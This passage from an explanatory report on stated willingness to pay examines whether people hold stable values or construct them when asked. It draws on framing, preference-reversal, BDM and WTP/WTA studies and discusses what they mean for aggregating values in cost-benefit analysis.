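# Stated willingness to pay: stable or constructed preferences, and what follows for combining many people's values

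## Willingness to pay and the two views of preference

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most money a person would give up to get something. Economists use it to value both things people buy in shops and things nobody sells, such as clean air. Suppose an interviewer calls a woman and asks what she would pay, as a one-time addition to this year's taxes, to protect a wetland an hour's drive from her home. She says $60. She may have already held that value and reported it as she would her age. Or she may have constructed it on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind, such as the last charity appeal she gave to, her liking for herons, or the size of her tax bill. Economic theory has traditionally assumed that the value exists before the question, but many psychologists who study decisions have concluded that people often construct it while answering.

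Governments rely on estimates of willingness to pay (WTP). The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* (EPA, 2024) name WTP as the agency's preferred measure of what an environmental rule is worth to the public.

### What the number is supposed to measure

Put more exactly, her WTP is the payment that leaves her as well off with the wetland as she was without it. Write *u* for her well-being and *y* for her income. Then

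*u*(*y* − WTP, wetland protected) = *u*(*y*, wetland drained).

If her income is $50,000 and her WTP is $60, she regards $49,940 with the wetland and $50,000 without it as equally good. She would be slightly better off paying $59 for the wetland than going without it, and slightly worse off paying $61.

Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take, in money, to give something up or put up with something. Here the woman starts with the wetland intact, and the payment has to make up for losing it:

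*u*(*y* + WTA, wetland drained) = *u*(*y*, wetland protected).

Whether an analyst should ask about willingness to pay or willingness to accept (WTA) depends on what people are entitled to. If the public has a right to the wetland, a developer should find out what people would accept for its loss. The two amounts can differ even for a perfectly consistent person, because her income limits what she can pay but not what she can demand, and because money is poor compensation for a place with no close substitute. Whittington, Adamowicz and Lloyd-Smith observe that survey researchers meet more and more policy problems that call for a WTA question, but most are still reluctant to ask one because they doubt the answers are reliable and are unsure when the question fits. The EPA uses "willingness to pay" for both amounts.

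### Stated answers, incentivised answers and market choices

The woman's $60 is a stated preference because she named the amount but did not pay it. Asking people in a survey what they would pay for a good with no market is called contingent valuation. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from people's actual choices. Someone who buys a coffee for $3 values it at $3 or more, and a market demand curve combines many such choices. According to the EPA's (2024) appendix on economic theory, the curve's height at each quantity is the most that anyone would pay for one more unit.

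People bear the cost of their market choices, which gives those choices an advantage as evidence over stated answers, but inferring value from them is less direct than it seems. *Preference Elicitation Methods and Equivalent Income* (Da Costa, Fleurbaey and colleagues, 2026) points out that the inference assumes perfect information, no constraints in the market and no distortions in behaviour, and that people do not choose many of the things that matter to them, including their health. Market choices also miss part of the wetland's value. An economist can estimate what it is worth to anglers and birdwatchers from the time and petrol they spend getting there, but a person who never visits and would still be sorry to see it go makes no market choice that shows its value to her. Economists call this non-use value, and stated preference is the only commonly used method that the EPA lists for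 estimating it.

So for goods like this one, analysts either ask people what they would pay or do without a figure. Da Costa and colleagues also describe the known weaknesses of asking. What people say they would pay may differ from what they do when the payment is real (hypothetical bias). Their answers may also shift with the frame (a feature of the description or question that doesn't change the options) or with an anchor (a number shown beforehand that gives no information about the good).

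Incentivised methods fall between surveys and ordinary purchases. A person states an amount, and her answer has real consequences. The best-known method is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, which Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964. The buyer states the highest price she would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than her bid, she buys the good at the drawn price. Otherwise, she doesn't buy it.

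Suppose a jar of honey is worth exactly $6 to a bidder. The table shows her gain in dollars for each combination of three bids and four draws.

| Her bid | Price drawn: $3 | $5 | $7 | $9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 (understating) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $6 (her true value) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $8 (overstating) | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

If she bids $4 for honey that is worth $6 to her, she misses a purchase she would have been glad of whenever the price falls between $4 and $6. Bidding $8 means she has to pay more than the honey is worth to her when the price falls between $6 and $8. At any other price, these bids have the same result as bidding $6. A low bid never gets her a lower price, because the draw sets the price and her bid determines only whether she buys. No bid does better than $6 at any draw, so she does best to bid her true value, whatever price she expects.

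People do not always see that bidding their true value is the best strategy. Schubert (2023), in *Using the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak Mechanism to Teach Willingness to Pay and Consumer Surplus*, ran the procedure with 238 economics students and a $10 bill, whose value nobody could dispute. The instructions told students to bid the bill's true value, and a short quiz followed. In the practice round, 64% bid $10. After more explanation, 93% did so in the round that counted. A student who bids $7 for a $10 bill has misunderstood the rules, since she knows what the bill is worth. An experimenter could not spot that mistake with a mug or a jar of honey, because the experimenter does not know what those are worth to the student.

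The range of prices in the draw should not affect anyone's bid, since the best bid is the true value whatever the range. Yet Bohm, in *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice*, reports that sellers tend to state different minimum prices when the experimenter changes the top of the range. *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* describes a growing number of experiments in which buyers' WTP changes with the distribution of prices, and notes a suggestion in the literature that only context-dependent preferences could explain this. If so, the procedure temporarily changes the preferences it is meant to measure. Confusion about the rules could also produce some of this pattern, and the $10 bill gives reason to expect some confusion. Under either explanation, the incentive gives a person a reason to report her value honestly but does not ensure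 that she has one.

### What a utility function needs

The theory behind all these measurements represents a person's preferences with a utility function, which assigns each option a number so that she prefers the wetland to a new library exactly when the wetland has the higher number. Such a function exists only if her preferences are complete (for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if she prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, she prefers *a* to *c*). Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, draws attention to two further conditions that economists had mostly taken for granted. Description invariance requires that equivalent descriptions of the options yield the same preference, and procedure invariance requires the same of equivalent methods of asking.

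Suppose the interviewer says that a plan will save 90% of the wetland, and the woman ranks the plan above the library. If the interviewer says instead that 10% of the wetland will be lost under the plan, she ranks it below the library. Both descriptions are of the same plan, so a single number for its value would have to be both higher and lower than the library's.

Using different methods of asking causes the same problem. Suppose she picks the wetland when offered a straight choice, but says she would pay at most $60 for the wetland and $80 for the library. If we ignore the slight effect of being a few dollars poorer, her choice implies that the wetland has higher utility for her, while her prices imply that the library does. Psychologists call this pattern a preference reversal. A theorist could fit one utility function to her choices and another to her prices, but then there would be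 no single amount that the wetland is worth to her.

Slovic draws a comparison with weighing two stones. One can put them on opposite sides of a pan balance and see which side drops, or weigh each separately on a sliding scale and compare the readings. Both methods identify the same stone as heavier, which is a large part of why people think of weight as a property of the stone.

### Three umpires

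In an *Anomalies* column, Tversky and Thaler (1990) illustrated different views of values with an old joke about three baseball umpires, who rule on each pitch. The first says, "I call them as I see them." On his view, values exist the way body temperature does, and people perceive them as best they can but may misreport them. The second says, "I call them as they are." On his view, people know their own values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." On his view, people commonly construct their values in the course of being asked. Tversky and Thaler thought that the research on preference reversals fitted the third view best.

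The thermometer and the multiplication table are both versions of what this report calls the stable view, on which a ranking or valuation exists before the question and stays the same across equivalent ways of asking. The thermometer version matters more because it can accommodate much of the evidence that seems to count against stable values. Someone who holds it can accept that the woman says $60 on Monday and $45 on Thursday, and attribute the difference to error around a steady value. Inconsistent answers therefore don't by themselves refute the thermometer version, though they do refute the multiplication-table version, on which people report their values exactly.

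The constructed view also has limits. Slovic applies it to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes, surgical treatments and environments. He argues that people have no "master list" of preferences to consult for these options. He singles out surveys about environmental changes, including changes to wetlands, as a task where one would not expect to find stable, well-articulated preferences. His argument does not imply that people also construct the value of something familiar, such as a coffee they have bought every morning for ten years.

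### Three meanings of "constructed"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "constructed", which people may use to mean that a preference is sensitive to context, that the person computes it when asked, or that it did not exist before the question.

Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2011), in *Values and preferences*, distinguish two meanings of "constructed." If it means that a preference changes across contexts, they argue, then preferences are always constructed, since context influences nearly every part of judging and choosing. Their main example is that what people want depends on their goals, which change with the situation. If it means that people calculate the preference while deciding, then preferences are constructed to different degrees, and how much people calculate depends on their goals, mental limits and experience.

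Neither of these does much to weaken WTP as evidence. An umbrella is worth more to a person when it rains, and a survey that picks this up is working properly. As for calculation, suppose the woman has never thought about the wetland in dollars, but she visits ten times a year and each visit is worth $6 to her. She multiplies and says $60 a year. She computed the number on the spot, but her settled tastes determined it, so a different interviewer with a different questionnaire should get the same answer.

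If the preference was absent, nothing in the woman's tastes, beliefs or habits before the interview made $60 a better answer than $20 or $150. The question partly determined the amount she gave. Her answer still shows how she responds to that question, but it is poor evidence of a value she held independently of it, so a policy that claims to respect her values cannot rest on it in the usual way.

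Experimenters cannot directly observe that a person has no value for something. They observe that her answers change with features that ought not to matter. This may happen because she reports a real value badly, because she has no value to report, or because the change is sensible. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, complain that writers on the subject often conflate "constructed" with "incoherent". They argue that no principle of rationality requires a person to hold a ready-made utility for every possible object, and that she could construct her preferences consistently. They add that a frame often carries information. Speakers are more likely to call a half-filled container "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" learns something about its history. Similarly, a respondent who hears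 how much of a wetland will be lost may reasonably guess that the interviewer regards the loss as large, and her answer may change because of that new belief.

A preference can also be partly absent, which seems the most likely case for a wetland. The woman may be sure that she would pay $10 and would not pay $500, but have no settled preference about the amounts in between. The formal theory can partly accommodate this. Da Costa and colleagues study equivalent income, a measure of well-being that subtracts from a person's income what she would pay to reach some reference condition, such as perfect health. Someone who earns $30,000 and would give up $8,000 for perfect health has an equivalent income of $22,000. Most applications assume complete preferences, but if analysts drop that assumption, the measure becomes a range with an upper and a lower bound. How much construction undermines a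 WTP figure would then depend on how wide the range is and where in it the question leads people to answer.

### From one person to many

An agency that decides about a wetland acts for many people. This report calls each of them a principal, meaning a person on whose behalf the agency decides and whose values the decision should reflect. The simplest way to combine their values is to add up what each would pay for a project and compare the total with the cost. If total WTP exceeds the cost, the project has positive net benefits. Among several possible projects, the efficient one is the one with the largest net benefits.

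Suppose three households would pay $90, $10 and $5 to protect a pond, and protection costs $60, which they split equally. They value it at $105 in total, $45 more than it costs, so the project passes. But two of the households lose, because each pays $20 for something it values at less. The usual defence is the potential Pareto criterion, which approves a change if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Here the household that gains $70 could give its neighbours the $10 and $15 they lose and keep $45. The criterion does not require it to do so. As the EPA acknowledges, efficiency in this sense depends on the size of the net benefits, not on who receives them.

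Many people have objected to that rule as unfair. But even someone who accepts it needs the amounts that go into it to mean something. Suppose the wetland example involves 100,000 households and a cost of $4 million. Suppose also that one reasonable wording of the survey draws an average answer of $60, for a total of $6 million, and another, equally reasonable, draws $30, for a total of $3 million. The agency would protect the wetland under the first wording but not the second. Adding more households would not help, because the same wording pushes all their answers in the same direction. Which total, if either, should the agency treat as the value these households place on the wetland?

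## Answers that change with the wording or the method of asking

The two averages in the wetland survey are hypothetical, but changing a few words has moved answers just as far in real experiments. The best-known case is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the 152 students who answered, 72% chose the certain programme.

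Another 155 students read about the same programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under the certain programme, 400 people would die. Under the gamble, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 people would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme. Since 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths, description invariance requires the two groups to choose alike, apart from chance differences between them. If the groups were alike, at least half of the students would have changed their choice with the wording, because at most 22% would have chosen the certain programme under both descriptions and at most 28% would have chosen the gamble under both.

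Tversky and Kahneman explain this by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each further gain or loss matters less to them than the one before. Saving 600 people then seems less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 looks worse than saving 200 for certain. Losing 600 seems less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so a two-thirds chance of losing 600 looks better than losing 400 for certain.

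FORRT's online atlas of replications lists four attempts to repeat findings from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, all successful. One of them, by Otterbring and colleagues (2021), found the disease effect with real diseases as well as hypothetical ones.

Critics have also asked whether the two descriptions are equivalent. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that the effect comes from an ambiguity, since a reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Joe and Leif (2013) tested this in *Exactly*, a post on the blog Data Colada, and reported that the effect survives precise wording. DeKay and Dou (2024) traced part of the effect to another feature of the original wording, which gives one number for the certain programme but both possible outcomes for the gamble. According to FORRT's entry on *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched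 Option Descriptions*, a framing effect remained when DeKay (2026) repeated their experiment with 1,697 people matched to US census data, even though 477 of them chose between fully described programmes. So incomplete wording explains only part of the shift.

### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Tests of procedure invariance keep the description fixed and change the method of asking. In 1968, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein noticed that people's choices between gambles depended mainly on the chances of winning and losing, while the prices they put on gambles depended mainly on the amounts of money. They reasoned that they could build pairs of bets that would produce preference reversals. Slovic describes how they tried this on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, in a study published in 1973. A typical pair looked like this, with each chip worth 25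 cents:

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Chance of losing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12 | 12 chips | 1/12 | 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12 | 79 chips | 10/12 | 5 chips |

Two bets, a safer one and a long shot, both pay 9 chips on average. Players first chose between them and later stated the lowest price at which they would sell each one. The choices split about evenly, but players put the higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% still priced the long shot higher. A player's choice was therefore almost no help in predicting which bet that player would price higher.

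In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that they could turn some players into "money pumps", who stuck to this pattern even when it cost them money. Suppose a woman prefers the safer bet but values it at $2 and the long shot at $4. An experimenter sells her the long shot for $4, lets her swap it for the safer bet, and buys that back for $2. She has lost $2 and holds no bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades.

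The economists David Grether and Charles Plott saw that this threatened the economic theory of choice. In 1979 they ran experiments that were, in their words, "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts that would make the reversals irrelevant to economics. One was that people might have behaved oddly because the original experimenters were psychologists, so economists ran the new sessions. Grether and Plott also paid participants special incentives, controlled for income and question order, and let people say they were indifferent. They checked whether people were stating high prices as a bargaining tactic, as a seller might, but the reversals persisted despite all these precautions.

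Other economists tested whether stronger incentives would eliminate reversals. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel (1982) raised the stakes and still found a substantial proportion of reversals. Reilly (1982) put the money on the desk in front of each participant and increased the possible losses, which lowered the rate somewhat, but reversals remained common. Later experimenters did eliminate them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But neither weak incentives nor the identity of the experimenter explains the reversals in ordinary one-off questions.

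### Which assumption fails

A reversal on its own does not show which part of the theory is wrong. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) set out the possibilities. Write *H* for the bet with the high chance of winning and *L* for the long shot, and write *C*(*H*) and *C*(*L*) for the prices a person states for them. She shows a reversal if

*H* ≻ *L* and *C*(*L*) > *C*(*H*),

where ≻ means "is preferred to". If procedure invariance holds, she is indifferent between each bet and the price she put on it. Writing ~ for indifference, we get

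*C*(*H*) ~ *H* ≻ *L* ~ *C*(*L*) ≻ *C*(*H*).

The last step holds because she prefers more money to less. The chain starts and ends with the same sum of money, so her preferences are not transitive. A reversal therefore implies that her preferences are intransitive, that procedure invariance fails, or both.

To tell these apart, the experimenters added a sum of cash that lay between the person's two prices and had her choose between it and each bet. Suppose she chose the safer bet over the long shot, but priced the safer bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. Her choices when she is offered $4 instead of each bet then have four possible patterns:

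| Long shot or $4? | Safer bet or $4? | What the choices imply |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $4 | Her choices go in a circle |
| $4 | $4 | She overpriced the long shot |
| Long shot | Safer bet | She underpriced the safer bet |
| $4 | Safer bet | She did both |

In the second row, for example, she said the long shot was worth $5 to her but gave it up for $4. Her choices are transitive, since she ranks the $4 first, the safer bet second and the long shot third. Only her price for the long shot conflicts with that ranking.

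The participants reversed their preferences at the usual rate of 40 to 50%. Only 10% of the reversals were intransitive, and the other 90% violated procedure invariance. Overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals. Bostic, Herrnstein and Luce (1990) reached similar conclusions with a somewhat different method. The breakdown into these causes does not allow for random error, which may have produced some of the reversals. "Overpricing" means only that the price is high compared with the person's choices. As Slovic points out, it does not imply that the choice reveals her true preference and that only the price is biased.

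### Why the long shot gets such a high price

The leading explanation is scale compatibility, the idea that an attribute of an option gets more weight when it is on the same scale as the answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so a person setting a price can start from the prize and adjust downwards, and people tend to adjust too little. Converting the chance of winning into dollars takes more mental work, which may reduce its influence. A question about money also draws attention to money.

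If scale compatibility causes reversals, they should become rarer when the prizes are not money. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990) compared bets for cash with bets for things such as a week's pass to all the cinemas in town or a dinner for two at a good restaurant. Reversals fell from 41% with cash to 24% with the other prizes. This is good evidence for scale compatibility, but the many reversals that remained cannot be explained by prices and payoffs both being in dollars. Schkade and Johnson (1989) found more direct evidence by using a computer to record how long people looked at each piece of information. Participants who reversed spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing. Those who didn't reverse showed little difference.

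Scale compatibility also predicts reversals when no risk is involved. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. People chose the earlier payment 74% of the time. When asked for the smallest immediate sum they would take in place of each payment, they valued the later one more highly 75% of the time, and over half of the participants reversed their preference. Some economists had proposed accounting for reversals by keeping transitivity and giving up a less central axiom of the theory. The obvious candidate is the independence axiom, but it concerns gambles, so giving it up does not explain reversals between two guaranteed payments.

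People's preferences can differ depending on whether they choose between two options or state what would make them equally attractive. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) described two highway safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life saved. When people chose, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one of the four figures missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Anyone who thought the programmes would be equally attractive if the one that saved more lives cost less than its actual $55 million should reject it at $55 million. By this reasoning, only 4% would have chosen it. The experimenters concluded that people who choose put extra weight on whichever attribute seems most important, partly because it gives them a reason they can defend.

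Preferences for environmental goods can also reverse with the method of asking. Irwin, Slovic, Lichtenstein and McClelland (1993) asked people about an improvement in air quality and an upgraded computer. People tended to choose the cleaner air but put a higher cash value on the computer, and 41% reversed their preference between the two methods. An official who asked these people to choose could report opposite public priorities from one who asked them for dollar amounts.

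### One option at a time or side by side

Answers can also depend on whether people see the options together (joint evaluation) or one at a time (separate evaluation). Suppose one wetland covers 4,000 acres and has a rotting boardwalk, while another covers 2,000 acres and has a new boardwalk. Someone who hears about only one wetland may not know whether its acreage is large, but she knows that a rotting boardwalk is bad. People who value the wetlands separately could then offer more for the smaller one, while people who see both offer more for the larger one.

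The psychologist Christopher Hsee called this the evaluability hypothesis. Wallimann, Sticher and Weibel (2026), in *Does fare communication format matter?*, summarise it as the idea that a comparison value makes a hard-to-judge attribute easier to assess and so gives it more weight. A reversal of this kind may be sensible, because the respondent can use the second wetland to learn something about how big wetlands are. But most surveys about public goods ask about one project, so the agency gets the answer people give without that information.

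### When willingness to pay is the steadier measure

The bets and the delayed payments make prices look less reliable than choices, but a large recent set of experiments suggests the opposite. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* (Lee, Mazar and Morewedge, 2026) reports 22 studies that changed the context of a decision and compared the effect on choices with the effect on WTP or WTA. In one study, 604 people considered two real lotteries. When they chose which ticket to receive, 93% preferred the lottery with the larger prize and a small possible loss. When they already held both tickets and chose which to give up, only 58% kept that lottery. Among people who stated prices instead, 93% and 90% valued it more in the two situations, respectively.

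Lee and colleagues attribute this to what people think about when asked about money. A person choosing between two apartments mostly compares them with each other. If she has to say what rent she would pay, she also thinks about what similar apartments cost, which reduces the influence of whatever else is on the list. If so, WTP should lose its advantage when none of the attributes tracks market prices.

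They tested this with a decoy, an extra option that makes one of the original options look better by comparison. In a study with 1,601 participants, apartments A and B differed in commuting time and one other attribute, and some people also saw a decoy similar to B but worse overall. The table shows the percentage who preferred B to A.

| Other attribute | Method | Without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
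| Time since renovation (tracks rents) | Choice | 19% | 43% |
| | WTP | 44% | 39% |
| Distance to supermarket (does not) | Choice | 49% | 65% |
| | WTP | 48% | 57% |

When renovation was one of the attributes, the decoy shifted choices but left the ranking by WTP about the same. When the supermarket replaced renovation, the decoy seems to have shifted both. The rise in the WTP ranking, from 48% to 57%, was only marginally significant by itself, but Lee and colleagues could not distinguish it from the rise in choices, and a separate study with 802 participants found a similar pattern.

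They also reran the disease problem with 203 people. Half chose a programme, and half said what percentage of its budget a government should be willing to pay for each. Across both methods, 63% preferred the gamble when the programmes were described in terms of deaths, compared with 29% when they were described in terms of lives saved. They detected no difference in the framing effect between the two methods. The result fits the explanation, because human lives have no market price to look up, although a share of a government's budget is not the same as an individual's WTP.

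This is discouraging for valuing the wetland, because WTP changed least with context for goods such as apartments and snacks, for which analysts already have market data. People have much less to compare a protected wetland with. Even where WTP held steady, the reason may partly be that people know market prices. Two people who both recall what apartments rent for will rank a large one above a small one whatever their own tastes. In another of the experiments, doubling the average rent in an imaginary city raised the median WTP for the larger apartment from $950 to $1,725. However, Lee and colleagues found that people would pay less than they thought the apartments would rent for, so their answers were not simply market estimates.

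The finding also concerns which option people value more, and leaves open how many dollars they state. Participants in the lottery study asked for more to give up a ticket than others would pay for one. The amounts can also change with the method of asking. Gao and Jung's *All Roads Lead to Rome?* reports five studies, with 2,941 participants, in which theoretically equivalent methods gave different estimates of WTP. People who accepted or rejected each price on a list showed lower WTP than people who wrote down a number. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure also gave lower estimates of demand than real choices did. An agency that adds up households' WTP is summing these amounts, so a stable ranking would not guarantee a stable total.

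### Fares in francs and in percentages

Wallimann and colleagues tested description invariance on choices much closer to ordinary spending. They surveyed 1,082 Swiss public transport passengers who travelled with an app that charged them by distance. Each respondent faced eight choices based on their own recent trips. The survey showed the actual trip and its fare alongside two alternatives with different departure times, travel times, routes and prices. Respondents picked one or said they would not have travelled by public transport.

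The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three price formats. If the actual fare was 43.25 francs, half would see an alternative priced at "CHF 59.20", a quarter would see "CHF 15.95 more expensive", and a quarter would see "37% more expensive". The screen also showed the actual fare, so anyone could convert one format into another.

The researchers expected both kinds of comparison to make people more sensitive to price, but on average neither did. They suggest that regular passengers already have a firm idea of what a trip should cost, so a printed comparison adds little. For fares below the median of 11.93 francs, however, percentages made people much more sensitive to price, probably because 20% off a 5-franc ticket sounds like more than 1 franc off. For higher fares, the format made hardly any difference.

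In their estimates, dividing the weight on a minute of travel by the weight on a franc gives the amount a passenger would pay to save a minute. On cheap trips, this WTP comes to about 10 francs per hour saved when prices are shown in francs and about 7 when they are shown as percentages. The calculation assumes, as the model does, that the format does not affect how much people mind the travel time itself. A planner deciding whether to build a faster local line would therefore value an hour saved about 30% less if the survey showed fares as percentages.

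Percentages strengthened the response to price when the two alternatives were fairly close in price and weakened it when the gap was wide. The effect reversed at a discount of about 47%, so an analyst could not correct for the format by adding a fixed amount to everyone's answer. The choices were hypothetical, and these passengers probably travelled more often and were more comfortable with technology than most. Wallimann and colleagues think this experience may have made the effects smaller than they would be among other people.

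### Inconsistent answers and missing preferences

If two scales disagree about which of two stones is heavier, we conclude that one scale is faulty, not that the stones have no weight. Preference reversals can be explained the same way. A gambler who chooses the safer bet but puts a higher price on the long shot may firmly prefer the safer bet and overprice the long shot because she starts from the size of the prize. Or her price may be right, and she may choose the safer bet because a high chance of winning is easy to justify. The experiments show that her choice and her prices cannot both accurately reflect one ranking. According to the 1990 diagnosis, the inconsistency arises in the step between methods rather than from circular preferences. Neither result settles whether she had a ranking in the first place.

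The stones differ from the bets, though, because well-made scales agree with one another, and we can usually say what is wrong with one that disagrees. Nobody has a comparable standard for the value of a gamble. To defend the gambler's preference as real, one would have to find conditions under which different methods agree, and then give a reason to think those conditions revealed her preference rather than created it.

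The choice of options also limits what the experiments can show. The casino bets have the same average payoff, and both disease programmes save 200 people on average. Experimenters pick pairs like these because a small influence can change which option people choose. Someone who reverses between two such bets may still consistently prefer either one to a bet she is almost sure to lose. Indifference does not fully explain the reversals, since Grether and Plott let people say they were indifferent and still found reversals. People can also lack a settled preference over part of the range, as may be true of the woman asked about the wetland.

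Suppose an agency words a survey in two ways and gets a total value for a wetland of $6 million from one wording and $3 million from the other. If both wordings describe the same project and give people the same information, at least one total misstates what the households would give up for it. The agency cannot tell from the gap which total is wrong, or whether the households hold values precise enough for any single total to be right.

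## Constructed preference or noisy report of a stable one

The gambler who chooses one bet but puts a higher price on the other may have had no ranking of the two until someone asked, or she may have had a firm ranking and made a mistake in one of her answers. Psychologists have described how people could form a ranking only when asked, largely by studying the gap between WTP and WTA. Economists have since calculated how many reversals ordinary mistakes could produce without any change of preference.

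### The gap between buying and selling prices

Limited incomes and a lack of substitutes can create some gap between willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) even for perfectly consistent people, but the gap researchers find is very large. Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, pooled studies that asked for both amounts for the same good. WTA averaged 3.28 times WTP overall, 6.23 times for environmental goods and 5.09 times for health and safety. The gap was smaller for ordinary private goods and among people with experience of valuing the good in real markets. Hypothetical questions and weak methods could not account for the whole gap.

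Economists usually put the gap down to loss aversion, the idea that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, set out the standard version. Suppose a mug would be worth *G* dollars to someone who treated losses and gains alike, and that she counts a loss λ times as heavily as a gain. If small sums matter to her in proportion to their size, then

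WTA = λ*G* and WTP = *G*/λ.

λ applies to what she loses, which is the mug when she sells and the money when she buys, so it raises the lowest price she will accept and lowers the highest price she will pay. With *G* = $6 and λ = 1.5, she would sell the mug for no less than $9 and buy it for no more than $4. On this account, the gap comes from a steady liking for the mug and a steady dislike of losses, so it is not evidence that she made up a value.

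Charles Plott, who had tried and failed to eliminate preference reversals in 1979, later doubted the loss aversion explanation too. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, revisited an experiment in which Jack Knetsch gave people coffee mugs and found them reluctant to trade. They found that the reluctance depended on the experimenter's procedure, and concluded that it was not evidence of loss aversion. Their finding doesn't explain what changes in a person's thinking when a different procedure changes her price.

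### Preferences as memories

In *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, Weber and Johnson suggest that a person who has to value something tries to recall how she reacted to similar things, an account they call preferences-as-memory. What she remembers depends on what she asks herself, what is already on her mind and what she has just recalled. They conclude that preferences are neither built from first principles each time nor completely stable.

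Query theory applies this to prices. A woman pricing her house searches her memory with a series of smaller questions, or queries, usually without noticing. She takes one kind of query at a time, in an order that depends on her task. As a seller, she starts with good points, such as the sunny kitchen and the quiet street, and turns to the bad ones only when no more good ones occur to her. A buyer may start with bad points, such as the damp cellar.

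The order matters because recalling some things makes related things harder to recall for a while. Weber and Johnson give the example of someone who has nearly remembered her new phone number when a customer service agent reads out the old one, after which she cannot recall the new one. In the same way, recalling the house's good points first makes some of its bad points harder for the seller to recall. She and the buyer may know the same facts about the house, but she thinks of more in its favour than the buyer does and names a higher price.

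Stephen Hoch's experiments in the 1980s support the step about crowding out. He had people list reasons why they would and would not buy a product, varying the order. They thought of more reasons for whichever list came first, and those who began with reasons to buy were more likely to predict that they would buy. This effect vanished when Hoch left time between the lists and the prediction, as one would expect if the interference is temporary. The second list then carried more weight.

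Johnson, Haeuble and Keinan (2007), in *Aspects of Endowment*, tested the whole account on the gap. Some participants owned a mug and could sell it, while others could choose between a mug and various sums of cash. Sellers and choosers thought of different things, in a different order, and those thoughts predicted the values they gave. The experimenters controlled the order in which people listed their thoughts. When sellers and choosers had to reverse their usual order, the gap disappeared. Changing the order also produced a similar gap among people who did not own a mug.

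This is strong evidence that the order of people's thoughts can change the prices they state. It is weaker evidence that order explains the whole gap in daily life, where sellers are not told to list the drawbacks first. It also does not rule out loss aversion, which may be a name for what this kind of search produces. Weber and Johnson say they do not necessarily see their account as a rival to such explanations, and offer it as a description of the thought processes behind them.

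Memory may also explain why buyers think so little about what else they could do with the money. Most people can quickly say what a can of cola or a flight from Los Angeles to Chicago costs. They find it much harder to name something that costs $400, because they remember prices by item rather than by amount. In the laboratory, people setting prices for a mug said plenty about the mug and almost nothing about other uses for the cash. A household stating what it would pay for a wetland probably has the same trouble recalling what it would give up.

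Someone who believes in stable values could accept nearly all of this. She could say that a person's real value is the one they would state if they recalled everything relevant at once, and that each order of thinking draws a biased sample of the same memories. Query theory is compatible with this view, because it does not specify which order, if any, gives the right answer. But questions can also change the memories, which is a problem for her view. Weber and Johnson cite research in which a single question about whether people intended to buy a personal computer raised purchases by about a third over the following months. If asking about a value changes what a person will later recall, then the complete set of relevant memories depends partly on who has questioned that person.

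### Steady answers that hardly agree

If buying and selling prices both come from one underlying value, people who would pay a lot for something should also demand a lot to sell it. Chapman and colleagues checked this in four surveys of 4,000 American adults in total, chosen to resemble the national population. In a typical question, participants had a ticket with a 50% chance of paying 10,000 points (about $10) and said which prices on a list they would accept for it. In another part of the survey, they received points they could spend on the same kind of ticket. Participants' pay depended on some of their answers.

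On average, people demanded 90% of a ticket's expected value to sell it and would pay 68% to buy it. Limited income and a lack of substitutes can explain little of this gap, because the stakes were small and the tickets paid only money. But in the surveys, only 58% of people demanded more than they would pay, while 12% gave the same figure for both and 30% would pay more than they demanded.

Across people, the two prices were uncorrelated or slightly negatively correlated, so a person's selling price was almost no help in predicting her buying price. An earlier paper from the same team, *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated Than You Think*, reports a correlation of around 0.15 to 0.2 in published experiments with students, which is still very low.

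Random error does not explain this result. Respondents answered each question about two different tickets, and the researchers used the second answer to correct for error in the first. If each price were one true value plus random error, this correction should have revealed a strong correlation, but it did not. The answers were also too consistent to be just noise. When respondents answered the same kind of question twice, their answers correlated at between 0.64 and 0.83, and some of that consistency remained six months later.

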